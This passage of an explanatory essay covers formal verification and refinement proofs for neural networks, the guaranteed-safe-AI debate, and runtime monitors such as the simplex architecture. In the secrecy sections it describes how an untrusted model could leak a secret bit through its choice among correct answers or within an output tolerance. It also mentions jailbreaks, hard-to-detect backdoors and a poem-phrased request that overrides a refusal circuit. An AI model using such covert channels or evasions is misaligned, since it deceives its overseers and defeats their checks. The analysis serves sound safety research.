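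Estimates could still be useful for comparing a network with an algorithm. One could estimate how often the step condition fails, rather than how often the final answer is wrong. This would give a tolerance stated as a frequency, as sampling does, but with better coverage of rare failures. However, the estimate would rest on a heuristic argument and require an abstraction map and a mathematical description of the inputs.

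### What cheap AI-written proofs change

Proofs now take much less effort to write. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Designing 102 proof strategies for a one-layer transformer was a lot of work for a small team, and AI systems could presumably now do much of it.

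Automated systems could also search for the interpretations. Gross told Filan that a proof gives such a system a target that is hard to game. An AI-written description of what a neuron does may merely sound convincing, but a short proof with a tight bound has to capture something real about the network. The length of a compact proof does not include the time spent finding it, so even a very long search would be acceptable.

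Using AI to write the proofs doesn't remove the error terms, however. GPT-6 Astra's argument about the grid controllers, for example, applies to the trained networks only under unproved assumptions. Axiom Math's agents started from a theorem that mathematicians had already proved, whereas a short proof of a tight bound may not exist for a trained network, and then a better prover won't find one. If small errors cancel for a reason that people have missed, AI may well discover it. Otherwise, someone has to change the network so that its errors are easier to bound, accept a long computation, or settle for an estimate.

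A prover also needs an exact statement to prove. Axiom Math's agents had one, but nobody has written an equally precise specification for most of what people want from a large language model, and a faster prover cannot supply one.

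## Which safety properties carry over from the algorithm to the network

A proof that a network matches an algorithm helps with safety only if the properties proved about the algorithm also hold for the network. Whether they do depends on the kind of property and on how closely the network matches the algorithm.

### Safety and liveness

Exact refinement preserves any property that we can check on one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of all runs it can produce, and a property by the set of runs that have it. If the network refines the algorithm, every run of the network is also a run of the algorithm. So if all the algorithm's runs have a property, all the network's runs have it too.

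Every such property combines a safety property with a liveness property. A safety property forbids something bad, such as sending data out after reading a file. A violation occurs within finitely many steps, and nothing that follows can undo it. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a reply to every request. No finite run can violate it, because the reply might still come.

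A proof by simulation matches the network's runs to the algorithm's one step at a time. If the network ever violated a safety property, it would do so by some step t, and the simulation would give the algorithm a matching run of t steps that violates the property too. So if we have proved that the algorithm has no such run, the network never violates the property.

Matching steps is not enough to preserve liveness. Suppose the algorithm receives a question and then answers it, while a language model may write notes to itself first. Lynch and Vaandrager allow the simulation to match each note to no step of the algorithm, but every condition would still hold if the model wrote notes forever and never answered. To rule this out, the proof needs a whole number that decreases with every note and can't fall below zero, such as the number of tokens left before the model has to answer. The proof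 must also show that the model never gets stuck. Clarkson and Schneider don't face this problem because they compare complete, infinite runs, in which a system that has stopped repeats its last state forever.

A feed-forward network always finishes, so liveness is a concern only for networks that run in a loop. For those networks, adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "answers within 1,000 tokens" is a safety property because we can check after 1,000 tokens whether the model has answered.

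If a safety property mentions the algorithm's internal variables, it carries over only as a statement about the values that the abstraction map computes from the network's activations. Suppose one variable is the distance to the nearest obstacle. A proof that this variable never falls below 2 metres then constrains the computed value, not the robot's actual distance. If the camera misses an obstacle, the computed value can stay above 2 metres while the robot drives into it.

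### Secrets and other properties of several runs

Refinement can destroy secrecy. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and the specification leaves open which. Someone who sees a 1 can't infer the secret, because the system could have output 1 whether the secret was 0 or 1. A system that always outputs the secret bit refines this one, since the specification allows each of its outputs, but it reveals the secret.

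Refinement may not preserve secrecy, because secrecy depends on which other runs were possible and refinement may remove them. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs, rather than on each run separately, a hyperproperty. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example. If a specification allows fast and slow runs that average 0.8 seconds, an implementation with only the slow runs refines it but may average more than a 1-second limit.

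Refinement preserves the hyperproperties that still hold when we remove runs. Robustness, the requirement that similar inputs give similar outputs, is one. A violation is a pair of runs with similar inputs and very different outputs, and removing runs can't create such a pair. Robustness also carries over, with a looser bound, when the network only approximates the algorithm. If a small change to the input changes the algorithm's output by at most d, and the network's output is always within ε of the algorithm's, then the same change to the input changes the network's output by at most d + 2ε.

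To check a requirement on pairs of runs, one can run two copies of the system side by side and verify an ordinary safety property of the combined system. Cordeiro and colleagues noted in 2025 that the verifiers' standard query language could not express such requirements without special tooling. The joint queries in the language's 2026 version should make this easier.

A language model can leak a secret while satisfying its specification, because a specification usually allows many good answers. Suppose a model has access to a secret bit and may greet users with either "Hi" or "Hello". If it says "Hello" exactly when the bit is 1, every greeting satisfies the specification but also reveals the bit.

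*Preserving Secrecy Under Refinement* (2006) defines a stronger form of refinement, in which the implementation leaks a secret only if the specification does. Proving this by simulation also requires showing that the implementation can match the specification's moves. The system that always outputs the secret bit fails this test because it can't produce the other value.

Another defence is to remove the system's choice among correct answers. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. An untrusted AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, though these bits could add up over many questions.

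A tolerance lets the network leak a secret even when only one answer is correct. If that answer is 3 and the network may be off by 0.01, it can return 2.99 when the secret is 0 and 3.01 when it is 1. Rounding the output before anyone sees it removes this signal.

### Keeping a margin

Approximate matching preserves safety if the algorithm leaves enough room for error. Suppose the algorithm's state a always stays at least m away from every unsafe state u, and the network's state c always stays within ε of a. By the triangle inequality,

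m ≤ |a − u| ≤ |a − c| + |c − u| ≤ ε + |c − u|,

so the network stays at least m − ε away from every unsafe state. If an algorithm keeps a robot at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and a network keeps the robot within 0.5 metres of the algorithm's path, then the robot stays at least 1.5 metres from every obstacle. With a tolerance of 2 metres or more, there would be no guarantee.

The 0.5 metres has to be a distance between positions, because two controllers whose steering commands are always close can still follow paths that drift apart. The error bound therefore has to cover the robot's movement as well as the network's calculations. It also has to hold for the whole run, since an error that grows by 1 centimetre per step uses up the 2 metres after 200 steps.

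Similar reasoning applies to goals. If the algorithm brings the robot to its charging station, the network brings it within 0.5 metres of the station, which may be too far to charge.

To leave this margin, the designer has to make the algorithm more cautious than the task requires, which rules out some safe actions. A robot that must stay 2 metres from obstacles when 1.5 would be safe can't use some narrow passages.

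### Properties with no margin

Whether a model prints a forbidden word is a yes-or-no question. If we defined a distance between texts, such as the number of words that differ, a tolerance of one word would still allow a forbidden word.

A language model scores every possible next token and, in the simplest case, prints the one with the highest score, so there may still be a margin between the scores before it chooses. Suppose the algorithm also computes scores, and gives 5.0 to a harmless word and 4.9 to a forbidden one. A network that matches these scores to within 0.1 may give the harmless word 4.9 and the forbidden word 5.0, and will then print the forbidden word. If the network matches each score to within ε, the choice is guaranteed to be safe only when the harmless word leads by more than 2ε in the algorithm's scores. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish between networks that have similar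 output values and networks that choose the same class.

Many models choose each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. A low score therefore makes the forbidden word rare but doesn't exclude it. If its probability is one in a million at every token, it has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million tokens.

### When the failures are the inputs that matter

A guarantee from sampling bounds how often the network fails to match the algorithm. If the algorithm is always safe, the network is unsafe at most that often. But these failures can be concentrated on dangerous inputs.

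Suppose the algorithm refuses every dangerous request, and the network departs from it on at most 1 request in 10,000. The worst possible failure rate on dangerous requests then depends on how common they are:

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Highest possible failure rate on these requests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% |

In the last row, the network could comply with every dangerous request and still meet the guarantee. This is plausible because dangerous requests are often unusual and some users search for ones the network will comply with. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months. The paper also mentions backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

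One remedy is to measure the failure rate on dangerous requests separately, although nobody knows the distribution of requests that future attackers will invent. Compact proofs of accuracy allow something similar. Jason Gross told Filan that they divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. The same method can therefore give the dangerous cases more weight, or require that no input fails. He warned that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

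### What the rest of the network can do

So far we have assumed that the match covers the whole network. Interpretability researchers usually explain only part of a network, and the other parts can override a safe rule that the explained part implements.

Suppose a language model must not reveal a password, and researchers find a circuit that recognises requests for the password. The model's lead is its score for refusing minus its score for revealing the password. The researchers prove that the circuit adds at least 10 to the lead on every such request. On ordinary prompts, the rest of the network raises or lowers the lead by at most 2, so the lead is at least 8 and the model refuses. But if the request is written as a poem, another part of the network subtracts 12. The lead can then be −2, and the model reveals the password even though the circuit still adds 10.

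A proof that the model keeps the password secret would need two further claims about every request in the domain:

- The rest of the network never changes the circuit's inputs so much that the proof about the circuit no longer applies.
- The rest of the network never lowers the lead by 10 or more.

The second claim is the margin argument with the rest of the network as the source of error. Neither claim requires understanding the rest of the network, but both require worst-case bounds on all of it, and nobody can currently prove tight enough bounds for a large model. The patching guarantee of Hadad and colleagues is similar in form. It holds for any values that the components outside a circuit take on a region of inputs, but it covers only small networks and small regions.

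Software engineers handle this problem with assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. For instance, a square-root routine may assume that its input isn't negative, and its caller must guarantee this. Engineers can then verify each component separately and check that some other component guarantees each assumption. Contracts can also list which parts of memory a component may change, and the programming language or the hardware can often enforce these limits.

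Transformers do not isolate their components in this way. Each block adds its result to a list of activations that all later blocks read, so any block can interfere with any later one. A contract for the circuit is therefore useful only alongside a contract for the rest of the network, and training does not enforce either one.

Many learned components have no specification at all, a related difficulty that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. They cite proposals by Seshia and colleagues (2022) to start from a specification for the whole system and automatically work out what each component must guarantee. For example, nobody can define correct object detection in general, but engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit anything. They might then derive that the detector must never miss an obstacle within braking distance. This works with boundaries that engineers have built, such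 as the one between a detector and a controller. Inside a single trained network, someone would first have to find the boundaries.

Putting the safety rule outside the network is often easier. For example, a filter that deletes a password from the model's output runs last, so nothing in the network can override it, and its few lines of code are easy to verify. But the proof covers only the exact string, so the model could still reveal the password by spelling it backwards.

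### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Specifying string deletion takes one line, but nobody has a complete specification of safe behaviour for a general language model, let alone a complete safe algorithm that the model could refine.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most dangerous AI systems should come with formal guarantees, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself may remain a black box because, in refinement terms, the guarantee covers its behaviour and not the method that produces it.

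They mainly argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain, especially against an adversary. They add that society already demands more than testing for aircraft and nuclear plants. They also compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

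The specification is hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. We could instead require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

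The paper ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Level 3 specifications are handwritten and cover limited properties. Level 4 specifications are written in logic, with neural networks defining terms such as "person". At level 5, AI systems assemble specifications from parts that humans have checked.

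The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a proof about n steps justifies a confidence of only (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 37% for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this showed only that the software was free of certain bugs, not that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

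Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the worst threats. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating years of a human body's life, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life. A commenter called this criticism unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

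Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He thinks that relying on a world model and a specification only shifts the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks its advocates claim too much.

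A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains why specifying safety is difficult even for ordinary software. We can prove that a program does what we want, and even that attackers can't make it do anything else, but it is much harder to prove that the program never harms anything outside itself. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every system the program might reach.

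Ammann answers that a world model only has to be sound, not exact. For example, it can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. Likewise, a safety specification can define the states to avoid without capturing everything people value. She adds that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so that others can check them.

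This answer works well for temperatures and distances but is less convincing for people. One commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible human reactions instead of predicting one. But if the set includes every possible reaction, almost no advice is provably harmless, and if it is smaller, someone has to justify what it leaves out, which is the gap Hatfield-Dodds describes.

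### Where the two sides stand now

Since 2025, the leading advocates have mostly promised guarantees about what AI systems produce rather than about the systems themselves. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that the most powerful networks write ordinary software, together with a proof that it meets a human-written specification, instead of being deployed themselves. A checker of about 300 lines can verify a proof of any length. At the time, AI systems succeeded on 27% to 82% of such software-and-proof tasks, depending on the programming language.

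Dalrymple directed a research programme based on these ideas, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme had dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems because general ones would soon have the necessary skills. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

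Ammann, who now leads the programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has turned to verified tools and software instead, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects AI systems to do most of the proving, so that trust depends increasingly on the specifications. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases in the specifications.

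In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel. The AI would work in isolation and produce software, perhaps including small single-purpose neural networks, along with proofs that the software meets certain criteria, and only the proved software would leave the container.

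This concedes part of the critics' case, because nobody is now promising to prove a general model safe. One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, had called the agenda "vaporware" and complained that its advocates discuss well-understood closed domains when defending its feasibility, but near-future AI in general when defending its importance. A verified firewall would demonstrate the approach in a closed domain, but would not settle how much of the overall risk such domains cover. Another commenter had asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could handle. According to the podcast's notes, Dalrymple estimates that tasks with provably unique solutions could eventually account for 5% to 12% of GDP.

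### Verifying a small part or a monitor

Existing refinement proofs also work only for narrow specifications. A small network that does one well-defined job can have an exact algorithm as its specification, and it may be possible to verify the network with a solver or a structured proof.

For a larger network, one can instead verify a monitor that switches to a backup controller in time. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs only as long as a more conservative backup could still bring the system back to safety. Suppose the backup needs 1 metre to stop a robot, and the robot moves at most 0.25 metres per step. The monitor hands over control whenever the nearest obstacle is less than 1.25 metres away. The untrusted network can then behave in any way within the speed limit, and nobody has to show that it implements an algorithm. The proof has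 to cover only the monitor, the speed limit and the backup's stopping distance. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the threshold rises to 1.35 metres.

Monitoring is useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee rests on assumptions. A contract with the world requires the world to behave as modelled, and a monitor can check this while the system runs. The critic who called the agenda vaporware thought monitoring an excellent idea, but overlooked these assumptions when objecting that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A monitor still relies on its sensors, though. If a neural network has to recognise obstacles in camera images, we again face the problem of specifying correct recognition.

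For a language model, the monitor has to act before the output leaves the system, since nobody can take back a message once someone has read it. The monitor can enforce only rules with exact definitions, such as a limit on payments or a list of permitted commands, which excludes "no harmful advice" because it still has no exact definition.

Even a perfect guarantee about one component does not cover anything outside it. Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe infrastructure with Tegmark, says he is focusing on protecting software, hardware and cryptography from attacks by AI. Another commenter replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure, which those protections would not cover.
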